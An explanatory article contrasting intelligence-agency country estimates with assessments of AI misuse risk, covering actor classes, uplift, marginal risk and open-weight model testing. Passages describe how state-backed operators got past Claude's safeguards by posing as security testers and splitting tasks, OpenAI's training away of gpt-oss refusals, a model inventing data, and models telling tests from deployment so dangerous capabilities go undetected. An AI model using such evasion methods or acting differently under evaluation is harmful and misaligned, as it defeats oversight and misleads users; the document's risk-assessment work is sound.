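# From a few state programs to many actors: who is assessed when judging AI hazards

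## How weapons programs are assessed, and why AI users are harder to count

Intelligence services assess weapons hazards mostly one country at a time. Analysts judge what a particular state could build and what its leaders intend to do, and they tell policymakers how confident they are in that judgment. In recent years, AI developers and governments have begun to assess a related hazard, which is that someone might use a general-purpose AI model to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack, since these models can write code and answer expert-level science questions. Assessors usually consider anyone who might try this rather than a particular person or group.

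Weapons intelligence analysts assess a country's program. Those who assess an AI hazard could focus on a state or an armed group, the model itself, a described type of user, or everyone with access to the model. They have not settled on one, and the choice affects what they count as evidence.

### How analysts make a country estimate

A country estimate is an intelligence judgment of what a named state can do and intends to do, with a stated degree of confidence. The most formal American version is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, produces it on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. The November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program is a good example because the government released its main judgments and Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reconstructed how the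 council wrote it.

An estimate starts with a question about a named state. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior executive branch or military officials and chairs of congressional committees can request one, and the National Intelligence Council can also start one itself. A national intelligence officer then drafts terms of reference, which set the questions. For Iran, the council decided in late 2006 to update a 2005 judgment, and Congress later required an Iran estimate by law. Four of the five questions were about decisions: what Iran intended, which domestic factors affected its choice, which external factors did, and what its leaders might do. Only the fifth was about Iran's current and projected capability to develop a weapon.

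Intelligence collectors look for evidence of a weapons program in the sites, people and purchases they can tie to a state. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two undisclosed nuclear sites, an enrichment facility at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. By March 2003 a private institute was analysing commercial satellite imagery of the construction at Natanz, and in June the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities as its agreement required. The 2007 estimate also contained judgments on what Iranian military entities had done under government direction and on whether Iran had imported weapons-usable material. Because all this evidence concerned one government, collectors knew where to look for more. The draft of June 2007 essentially repeated the 2005 finding that Iran sought nuclear weapons, but continued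 collection produced new intelligence that stopped the draft just before final approval. The estimate released in November opened with the judgment that Iran had halted its weapons program in fall 2003.

Analysts judge capability from the evidence. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to. They judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, and that late 2009 was the earliest possible date but very unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and thought 2013 was the earliest likely year. Analysts can estimate such dates when they know which step limits a program's pace. Treverton points out that for Iran this step was accumulating fissile material rather than designing the weapon, and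 he faults the key judgments for leaving that out.

Assessors judge intent separately, and that judgment is more fragile. The council stated at the outset that it did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons. The agencies had high confidence in the 2003 halt and moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping its option open, but they did not know whether it intended at the time to build a weapon. Because the halt had followed exposure and international pressure, they inferred that Iran's leaders were weighing drawbacks against benefits, which suggested that more pressure and some inducements might prolong the halt. They also called any decision to give up the weapons goal "inherently reversible". They cautioned that their ten-year time frame was better suited to judging capabilities than intentions.

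The agencies' representatives then go through the draft line by line. For Iran, this took several rounds of several days each. Collectors review the sources behind the text, and the agency heads approve the result.

What reaches the reader is a set of conclusions with a stated likelihood and confidence. The current rules for both stand in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives seven bands of probability, with two permitted terms for each:

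| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment depends on the grounds for it, not on how likely the event is. In the 2007 Iran estimate, high confidence generally meant good information or a question that allowed a solid answer, while low confidence meant questionable or fragmentary information. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence in a guess that it is likely. Readers easily confuse the two, so ODNI's current directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same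 sentence. The Iran estimate, which predates the directive, combines them in its judgment "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would reach a certain capability.

According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used terms of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

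Five parts of the method do most of the work:

1. The program has a known owner. A government directs it, so each new fact about a site or a purchase has a file to go into, and policymakers have someone to sanction or negotiate with.
2. The work leaves observable signs, such as construction, imports and nuclear material that inspectors can count.
3. Analysts pair capability with intent, and both belong to the same actor. A state that could build a weapon but does not want one calls for a different policy from a state that wants one and cannot build it.
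4. Indicators give warning. ODNI asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the developments that would change a judgment if collectors detected them. For Iran, a return to covert enrichment would be an obvious candidate.
5. Analysts state uncertainty in a disciplined way, with fixed terms for probability and a separate account of how good the evidence is.

This doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the Iraq estimate showed, but it gives analysts a target and a way to find out if they were wrong.

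### One model and hundreds of millions of users

An assessor of an AI model can examine the model but does not know which users might misuse it. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If one in a million of them wanted to cause mass harm, that would be at least 700 people, and at one in a hundred million it would be at least seven. Assessors do not know the true rate.

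A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause the harm being assessed. AI assessors lack names, so they tend to work with an actor class, a described type of threat actor such as a novice or a well-resourced team. A novice has a basic technical education but no specialist training in the harmful task. Companies already base decisions on these descriptions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

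AI developers and intelligence analysts both use the phrase "cannot rule out", but they mean different things by it. The glossary of the 2007 Iran estimate reserves "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or remote event with consequences grave enough to warrant a mention. When developers say their tests could not rule out help to novices, they mean that the tests failed to exclude a capability. They are not estimating how likely it is that a novice will use it to do harm. Adding safeguards may still be the right response, but the phrase conveys less information than it would in a country estimate.

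How much an assessor can see depends on how people reach the model. People can use a hosted model only through its provider's service, so the provider can log what each account asks for and close accounts, though an account does not necessarily identify a person. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download, run and modify, leaving the developer with no log of use. Policymakers could adjust when US agencies revised their view of Iran between 2005 and 2007, but a developer that revises its view of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

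Another difficulty is that with AI, capability and intent are split between different parties, whereas in Iran both belonged to one government. The model supplies some of the capability, and the user supplies the rest along with the intent. The developer is the only party everybody can identify, and it usually wants no attack to happen. Knowing who owns the model therefore helps an assessor much less than knowing who owned Natanz.

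Because AI users are hard to count, assessors measure uplift, the improvement in an actor's performance that comes from using an AI model. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which is the set of existing tools and models the assessor compares with the new model. In a hypothetical test, 10% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 25% complete it with a new model, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the baseline is instead an older open-weight model, with which 22% succeed, the uplift is only three points. Both figures are correct, but readers learn very little from either one if the developer doesn't name the baseline.

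Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what actors could already do with existing tools and models. Like uplift, it is a comparison, but of harm in the world rather than performance. To estimate marginal risk from a test result, assessors also need to know how many people would try, how often success at the test task would lead to success at the real one, and how much damage would follow. A laboratory test does not show how many people would try, which is roughly the question of intent again.

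Treverton distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Better information would solve a puzzle, such as how many centrifuges are at a site, but counting can't settle a mystery, which depends on things like what a government intends and how it will respond to pressure. He warns that analysts are tempted to turn mysteries into puzzles, and he thinks this happened with Iraq in 2002, when the question narrowed to whether Saddam Hussein had the weapons. The temptation seems at least as strong for AI assessors, because model performance is a puzzle and they can rerun a test next month, while the behaviour of several hundred million users is mostly a mystery.

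Even determining what a model can do has become harder. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Intelligence analysts face a roughly similar problem in denial and deception, which ODNI lists among the factors that affect the quality of a source. But in Iran's case the government under study did the concealing, whereas tests of a model become less reliable whatever its users intend.

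Side by side, the two cases look like this:

| | Country estimate | Assessment of an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of actors | One named state | Hundreds of millions of users, with an unknown number of would-be attackers |
| Ownership | One government directs the program | A known developer makes the model; users' projects have no common owner |
| Observability | Sites, imports, imagery, inspections | Logs and accounts for hosted models; no log of use for open weights |
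| What is measured | The state's capability and intent | The model's test performance and the uplift it gives |
| Decision that follows | Diplomacy, sanctions, inspection or military action | Whether to release the model, with which safeguards, and whether to publish the weights |

### Threat assessment and risk assessment

Much of the contrast between assessing weapons programs and assessing AI users comes from the difference between threat and risk, two words that people often use interchangeably. In a threat assessment, analysts judge whether a particular actor is able to do harm and intends to. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records that participants in a 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defined a threat this way. In a risk assessment, analysts estimate how likely a possible event is and how much harm it would do, and they can do this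 without a suspect.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines "threat" broadly enough to include natural events. For a deliberate attack, threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, given both intent and capability. Vulnerability, which reflects the defender's weaknesses, is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequences together. In the simplest version, it is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance of success and by the damage.

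A country estimate leaves most of that calculation to others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, these documents focus on foreign developments and do not compare US and foreign capabilities. They also tend to rank outcomes by probability and give less room to consequences. Treverton cites a review of 379 declassified estimates by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who found only one that set out several scenarios with rough probabilities and gave each about equal space, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union. Giving less room to consequences is tolerable when the reader has one state to worry about and can judge the stakes from general knowledge. It works less well for an AI hazard, where the typical user poses no danger and nearly all of the concern is about rare users and large losses.

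Expected harm is the quantity that handles such cases. It is the probability of an event multiplied by its damage, summed over the actors who might cause it. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* contains the same sum with biological agents in place of actors:

R = Σ pᵢ E(Cᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that someone uses agent i, E(Cᵢ) is the expected consequence if they do, and R is the total. If i stands for actors instead, a country estimate informs one fairly well-studied term of the sum. An AI assessor faces a very long sum in which almost every term is close to zero, but the terms can still add up. A hundred thousand people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a given amount of damage contribute as much expected harm as one actor with a one-in-ten chance. Whether real populations resemble this example is an empirical question,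 and small errors in a tiny probability become large when multiplied by a hundred thousand.

US intelligence agencies have so far kept their list of actors. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment treats AI more as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups than as an actor or capability in its own right.

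People disagree about who or what to assess when judging AI hazards. Some would keep assessing states and organized groups, because they think serious harm takes resources and a settled purpose as well as information. Others would assess the model, and ask only what it adds to the tools attackers already have. A third group wants to estimate the risk from the whole population of possible attackers, most of whom no agency will ever identify. AI developers have mostly compromised by describing classes of actor and setting thresholds for how much a model may help each class. The disagreement depends on three factual questions: how well intelligence methods have worked when the actor was not a known state, whether AI help does more damage when it reaches many weak actors or a few strong ones, and how much anyone can observe about the people who use these models.

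## The view that states and organized groups should stay the unit of assessment

Some specialists in weapons proliferation think AI assessors should keep studying states and organized groups. They argue that only an organization can build and use a weapon capable of killing large numbers of people, because the work requires recruiting people with the right skills, keeping them together for years, and producing and delivering the material, usually in secret. Few organizations have managed this. Governments can name most of those that might manage it now, and analysts already study them. A chatbot mainly supplies information, and these specialists think a lack of information seldom stopped earlier programs.

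### Why information is not enough

The argument rests on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and working beside others, and can't fully write down. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits Kathleen Vogel with identifying the need for it in biological weapons work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, looked for its effects in past programs and found that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success, even for the US and Soviet programs. Much depended on how well the scientists shared their practices and learned from one another. In her later book of the same title, for which she interviewed veterans of both programs, she describes bioweapons development as slow and expensive, and says it rarely achieves the expected results however much a government invests.

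Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people hiding their work can't talk freely to those who could help them. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in smaller efforts, including those of South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. If she is right, a small cell hiding from the police should find the work harder than a government laboratory does, even with the same documents.

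The historical numbers fit this account. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) count only about two dozen countries that have had organized biological weapons programs since the start of the twentieth century, with at most ten active at once, in the late 1970s. Most of these programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons, but the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to disseminate biological agents on a large scale.

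Forecasters who looked mainly at the spread of technology have sometimes expected much worse than what happened. Adalja recalls that in 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. One missed forecast is weak evidence, but Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley would expect this kind of error from people who equate access to biology with the ability to make a weapon.

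In a podcast interview summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley says that new tools, including AI, require new forms of expertise to solve the problems they create. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, assessors overestimate the importance of knowledge that people can write down and underestimate hands-on skill and the difficulty of joining the stages of development into a working whole. The resulting policy advice is to stop would-be attackers from acquiring expertise and integrating the stages, rather than turning first to regulation of each new technology. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, similarly complains that biological threat assessors now give most of their attention to the AI technology itself.

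This is a strong argument about the past, but almost all the evidence comes from programs that ended before anyone could ask a language model for help. A good model might explain why an experiment failed, as a patient colleague would, which is part of what isolated workers have lacked. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the middle position that the risks from AI might not be transformative, but that AI could still erode the tacit-knowledge barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardized. Tacit knowledge protects the public only while the work requires hands-on skill, and assessors can't determine from history when that will change.

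### Capability and intent at the Livermore workshop

Participants in the March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory went through the likely actors one by one. For four states and for terrorist groups, they judged capability and intent separately. Buchanan and colleagues record these judgments:

| Actor | Capability | Intent to use biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | Almost certainly able to develop them; likely has significant stockpiles | Likely intends wide use against South Korea in a large-scale war |
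| Russia | Almost certainly able; likely has significant stockpiles | Unclear |
| China | Almost certainly able; stockpiles unknown | Unclear |
| Iran | Almost certainly able; probably no stockpiles | Unclear |
| Larger terrorist groups | Some likely able, or could become so if motivated | Almost none |
| Apocalyptic groups | Too few and too small to have the resources | Clear in some cases |

The participants thought that most terrorist groups lack the intent to use biological weapons because they use violence for political ends and want dramatic attacks that the public will immediately connect with them or their cause. A biological attack might go unnoticed at first and might never be traced to the group behind it, so explosives serve the purpose better. Apocalyptic groups are an exception because some of them want mass death without any political aim, but the participants thought that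 a usable weapon would remain too difficult for small groups and individuals to make. They reasoned that emerging technologies could help with parts of the work but would not replace the many skills it takes. One participant argued that only a few apocalyptic groups had ever tried to use biological weapons and that one had succeeded, the Rajneeshee movement in Oregon in 1984.

The record of bioterrorism attacks is correspondingly short. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022, cited in Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) found 33 in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. They killed nine people, injured 806, and made up about 0.02% of the terrorist attacks in the database. Almost a third of the 33 were part of a single episode, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The true number may be higher, since a covert attack can pass for a natural outbreak.

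The workshop summary says the near absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". It lists several possible reasons, including a stronger taboo than people often presume and the appeal of other weapons. It also states that technical barriers "seem low", which is hard to reconcile with the terrorism panel's view that a usable weapon is beyond individuals and small groups. The reason matters for AI because a model that supplies some of the needed skill removes part of what has kept people safe if would-be attackers have mostly failed for lack of skill, but changes little if hardly anyone has wanted to try, at least until someone does.

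Cross and Carus think states have mostly stayed away from biological weapons because they found little military use for them, which also meant they gave up little by signing treaties against them. This account of motive is plausible for governments, but it explains less about a person who wants to kill indiscriminately and has no military aim.

Knowing which state to assess also does not guarantee understanding its program. Some Livermore participants were sceptical of the official assessments because little public information corroborates them. They disagreed about how to interpret China's silence about biological weapons since a 2020 defence paper that disclaimed interest in offensive ones. Cross and Carus go further and judge intelligence methods "largely incapable" of detecting covert biological programs, particularly small ones, because the research looks almost the same as civilian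 science. In the Second World War, the Allies overestimated the German program and had little idea of the extent of the Japanese one. Late in the Cold War, US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet program. Intelligence collectors can still use a list of states to decide where to look, but it helps them less than it does in the nuclear case.

### Hersman and Nelson's criticism of AI companies

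In the TIME opinion article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the people who test AI models for these hazards, most of whom work at companies, are imagining the wrong attacker. They describe the field as fixed on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and accuse it of leaving threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

Hersman and Nelson also object to which weapons companies test for. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details on chemical weapons or improvised explosives. These weapons involve different technical steps, so a model's result on one is little guide to its results on the others, and Hersman and Nelson want separate tests. They also think an actor who uses AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so companies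 watching only for the worst case would miss the warning. This complaint is separate from the one about who is assessed, since a company could add tests for every kind of weapon and still assume a lone attacker in each.

Hersman and Nelson think the gap exists because neither side has enough information. Companies lack classified intelligence about what particular states and groups are trying to do. Governments don't fully understand what the models can do and don't have the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with clearance on both sides would combine this information and look for threats that neither side could see alone. They concede that this would take more innovation than anything attempted before.

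Suppose an intelligence service in such a partnership believes that a state's weapons program has been stuck at one stage for several years. A company acting alone would not know this, and might test its model on stages the program has already mastered. If the service shared what it knew, the company's testers could check whether the model helps with that stage, and its investigators could search their logs for accounts asking about it. The testers could then measure uplift against a definite baseline, the current abilities of a real program.

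The proposal has drawbacks that the article doesn't discuss. Outsiders could not check conclusions that rest on classified intelligence. The company's part of the proposal also depends on logs, so it would not cover open-weight models.

Hersman and Nelson call for attention to "more probable" threats but give no estimates. The Livermore participants would also put states and groups first, but the two sources differ on how worried to be about terrorist groups. The participants were cautiously optimistic that bioterrorism would stay rare because the groups able to do it don't want to. Hersman and Nelson still want companies to consider individuals. They warn that AI could let "anyone" get around export controls, so their proposal is best read as restoring states and groups to the list of actors alongside individuals.

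### AI in the 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment

In the March 2026 edition of its annual unclassified threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) treats AI almost entirely as something that states possess and compete over. The technology chapter opens by describing leadership in AI and quantum computing as a source of national power. It names China as the most capable competitor and states that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It mostly describes government uses of AI: targeting in recent conflicts, weapons design, uncrewed vehicles, intelligence analysis, and offensive and defensive cyber operations. No passage discusses an individual using an AI model to do harm.

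The pages on weapons of mass destruction follow the same pattern. The agencies say governments are modernizing and expanding their arsenals because they perceive threats and are competing with other states. They expect advances in biotechnology to create new dangers, and give bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing as examples, but not AI.

The agencies are more guarded about capability than the Livermore participants were. They judge that Russia, China and North Korea "probably" still have the know-how and the means to make and use long-familiar pathogens and toxins. The Livermore participants judged that those three countries and Iran "almost certainly" could develop biological weapons. On ODNI's scale, "probably" means 55–80% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. The gap may partly reflect the fact that developing a weapon is less demanding than producing and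 using one. The agencies also write that Iran, before the war that began in February 2026, had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. A government can intend to do such research without any plan to use the result.

The assessment doesn't mention individuals when it discusses AI, but that isn't a finding that they pose no danger. It concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year. Elsewhere, the agencies consider classes of actors as well as named ones. They judge that the most likely terrorist attack inside the United States would come from a lone offender based there, and report that teenage Islamist extremists accounted for a significant portion of US-based plotting in 2025. In the pages on space, they observe that falling costs have given a wider range of state and nonstate actors access to capabilities that once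 belonged to a few governments, but they don't make the same point about AI models.

Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, came closer to it when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. She expected AI to accelerate cyber threats. Her only concrete example of AI misuse was an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort government, healthcare, emergency-service and religious organizations. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but her written statement does not name a country or any other actor.

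### A state-sponsored group using a commercial model

At least one well-documented case supports continuing to study states. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators used Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

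The operators got around the model's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the campaign into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes in a few minutes after hours of automated work. The model also slowed the operators down by overstating its findings and occasionally inventing data, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

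The case supports the organizational view. Anthropic calls the operation "well-resourced" and professionally coordinated. The group had built its own software framework around the model, had a list of valuable targets, and apparently passed its access on to other teams after the first intrusions. A novice with the same subscription would have had none of this. The group also used a commercial service that recorded its activity, so the company could ban the accounts, notify victims and work with the authorities.

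The Anthropic case is less helpful to anyone who wants assessors to start from a list of known actors, because Anthropic noticed suspicious activity first and identified a state-sponsored group afterwards. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic made the attribution with "high confidence", but Anthropic's published report does not give the evidence for naming China. The 2007 Iran estimate, by contrast, defined what it meant by high confidence.

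The group had relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Anthropic also inferred that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of the same kind, which is a reason to look beyond states.

### People who become capable because of the model

The main objection to keeping states and groups as the unit of assessment is that it leaves out people who could cause mass harm only with AI's help. An assessor who starts with a list of known actors asks how a model would help each of them. Someone who had no such capability before the model existed has no file and no known associates, so they won't be on the list. Agencies can add people as they discover them, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the first sign of such a person may be an attack.

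According to the Livermore judgments, larger terrorist groups could build a weapon but don't want one, while apocalyptic groups want one but can't build it. A better AI model wouldn't make the larger groups want a weapon, but it might give apocalyptic groups, and individuals who share their aims, the ability they lack. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, accept that some individuals and groups still face barriers such as access to laboratories, but think technological progress is breaking those barriers down.

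Defenders of the organizational view reply that intent and organization remain scarce. Millions of people can learn a procedure from a model, but nearly all of them will have no wish to use it. The few who do still need materials, equipment, a place to work and usually accomplices, and looking for these exposes them to ordinary police work. On this argument, counting users greatly overstates how many people have become newly capable. Most of those who remain would be trying to form groups, which intelligence services know how to look for.

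The scarcity of intent keeps the number of capable attackers small, but AI could still multiply that number. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people in the world want to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon and that one in a thousand of them could do it. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.2. If AI raises the share to one in a hundred, the expected number rises to two, even though no more people want to attack. That tenfold increase would be important for a weapon that could kill very many people. The scarcity of intent is therefore a good reason to doubt alarming claims based on the number of users, but not to ignore the people missing from the list.

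This view also assumes that intent stays fixed while capability changes. Cross and Carus doubt that new technology drives states to build biological weapons, but they write that capabilities, including potential ones, can shape intent. They describe scientific advisers who persuaded governments to start programs with only a vague idea of how the weapons might be useful. Something similar could happen on a small scale if a person with a grievance learned that a plan he had dismissed as fantasy was feasible. Nobody has good data on how often that would happen.

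The scarcity of organization is a better defence against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. A biological attack needs physical work, and the tacit-knowledge argument applies to it with some force. A model can do almost all the work of a cyberattack, and many people want to commit one because it can make money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers used to have over lone criminals. The cases ranged from a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations to a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits. This is one company's reading of the misuse it happened to catch, and skilled state services are presumably better at avoiding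 detection than students. Even so, an assessor who had listed only states and established criminal groups would probably have missed the undergraduates.

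## The view that assessment should measure what a model adds

Other specialists would assess a model's marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with it than without it. The Livermore participants judged what each actor could do with the means it has. Someone assessing marginal risk keeps the actors the same and changes the tools, and so judges the model rather than North Korea or an apocalyptic group.

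The expected-harm sum makes it clear what happens to the actors. If i stands for an actor, the marginal risk M of a model is

M = Σ [pᵢ* E(Cᵢ*) − pᵢ E(Cᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the chance that actor i causes the harm with existing tools, and E(Cᵢ) is the expected damage if they do. The starred terms are the same quantities once the model is available. Every actor is still counted, but those for whom the model changes nothing contribute zero. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack this year, with or without the model, while a thousand amateurs each go from one chance in a million to three in a million. The state is much more dangerous, with 0.02 expected attacks against the amateurs' combined 0.003 with the model. But the state adds nothing to M, while the amateurs add 0.002.

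Nobody knows the real probabilities, so assessors mostly compare test scores instead.

### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of measuring what a model adds into a six-step procedure, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The procedure compares models with widely available weights against closed models and older technologies such as web search. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that release or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. One of the cases the paper takes through all six steps is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. Attackers can exploit the flaws it finds, while defenders can repair them.

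Kapoor and colleagues call the first step "threat identification". The assessor names the misuse, describes how it would happen, and states who the malicious actors might be and what resources they have, since a lone hacker works differently from a state-sponsored team. For vulnerability detection, their list of actors is individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers. A marginal-risk assessment therefore also begins with the threat actor, but the assessor writes the actor down as an assumption, whereas analysts making a country estimate reach a conclusion about the actor. The rest of the analysis depends on that assumption, because a model that helps a hobbyist a great deal may add nothing to what an intelligence service already has.

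The next factor is "existing risk (absent open foundation models)", the amount of harm people already do or could do without these models. Attackers have used automated tools to find flaws for years, and some of these tools are free. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one good flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. The size of the existing risk depends heavily on the attacker's resources.

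Under "existing defenses (absent open foundation models)", the assessor describes how society copes now. Organizations layer their defences so that one unrepaired flaw does not expose everything. They run the same detection tools on their own software, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.

The model enters the analysis only at the fourth step, "evidence of marginal risk". In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate vulnerability detection. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. The risks from open and closed models also looked fairly similar. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, but it would struggle to tell attackers from honest engineers, who also ask models to find flaws in code. When Kapoor and colleagues gave a piece of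 flawed code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, both found the flaw.

The fifth step is "ease of defending against new risks", in which the assessor tries to anticipate how defences will change in response to a threat. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to add language models to their tools, as Google had already done in its malware detection service. They also expected defenders to gain more from the models than attackers would, because defenders have better access to the systems they protect.

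The last step, "uncertainty and assumptions", lists what the conclusion depends on. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for vulnerability detection as low. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. They judged the marginal risk considerable because open image models had already caused documented harm of this kind, users could adapt the models to depict a particular person, and good defences seemed hard to find.

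The low rating for vulnerability detection is more than two and a half years old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that AI agents have since found previously unknown flaws in software. Anyone repeating the exercise today would have to rewrite the fourth step and might no longer accept the assumptions in the sixth. Writing the steps down lets a reader see which ones are out of date.

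Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. At least four gave no evidence of marginal risk. A study of biological misuse specified the actor, an individual without training, but didn't compare the model with what that person could learn from the internet. A study of cyber risk didn't clearly identify an actor. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models have made things worse.

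### NTIA's 2024 report on open weights

The US government took up the same question. An October 2023 executive order told the Department of Commerce to report to the president on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024.

NTIA looked at what open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

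NTIA's approach places the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. This is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but riskier for model weights, because by the time there is enough evidence from a model to justify restricting it, people will already have downloaded it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger of the two models before the release. Developers of other open-weight models had usually reported how often their model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates reveal little about an open model, because anyone with some skill can train the refusals away. OpenAI's researchers trained them away themselves and then tried to make the model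 as dangerous as they could. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material.

The study assumes an adversary who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's "High" danger threshold in biology, by contrast, concerns novices. A model reaches it by giving them meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. The study therefore combines an expert who modifies the model with a novice who uses the result. This makes sense for open weights, since the expert can publish the modified version.

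The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both fields.

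| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological risk | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly better |
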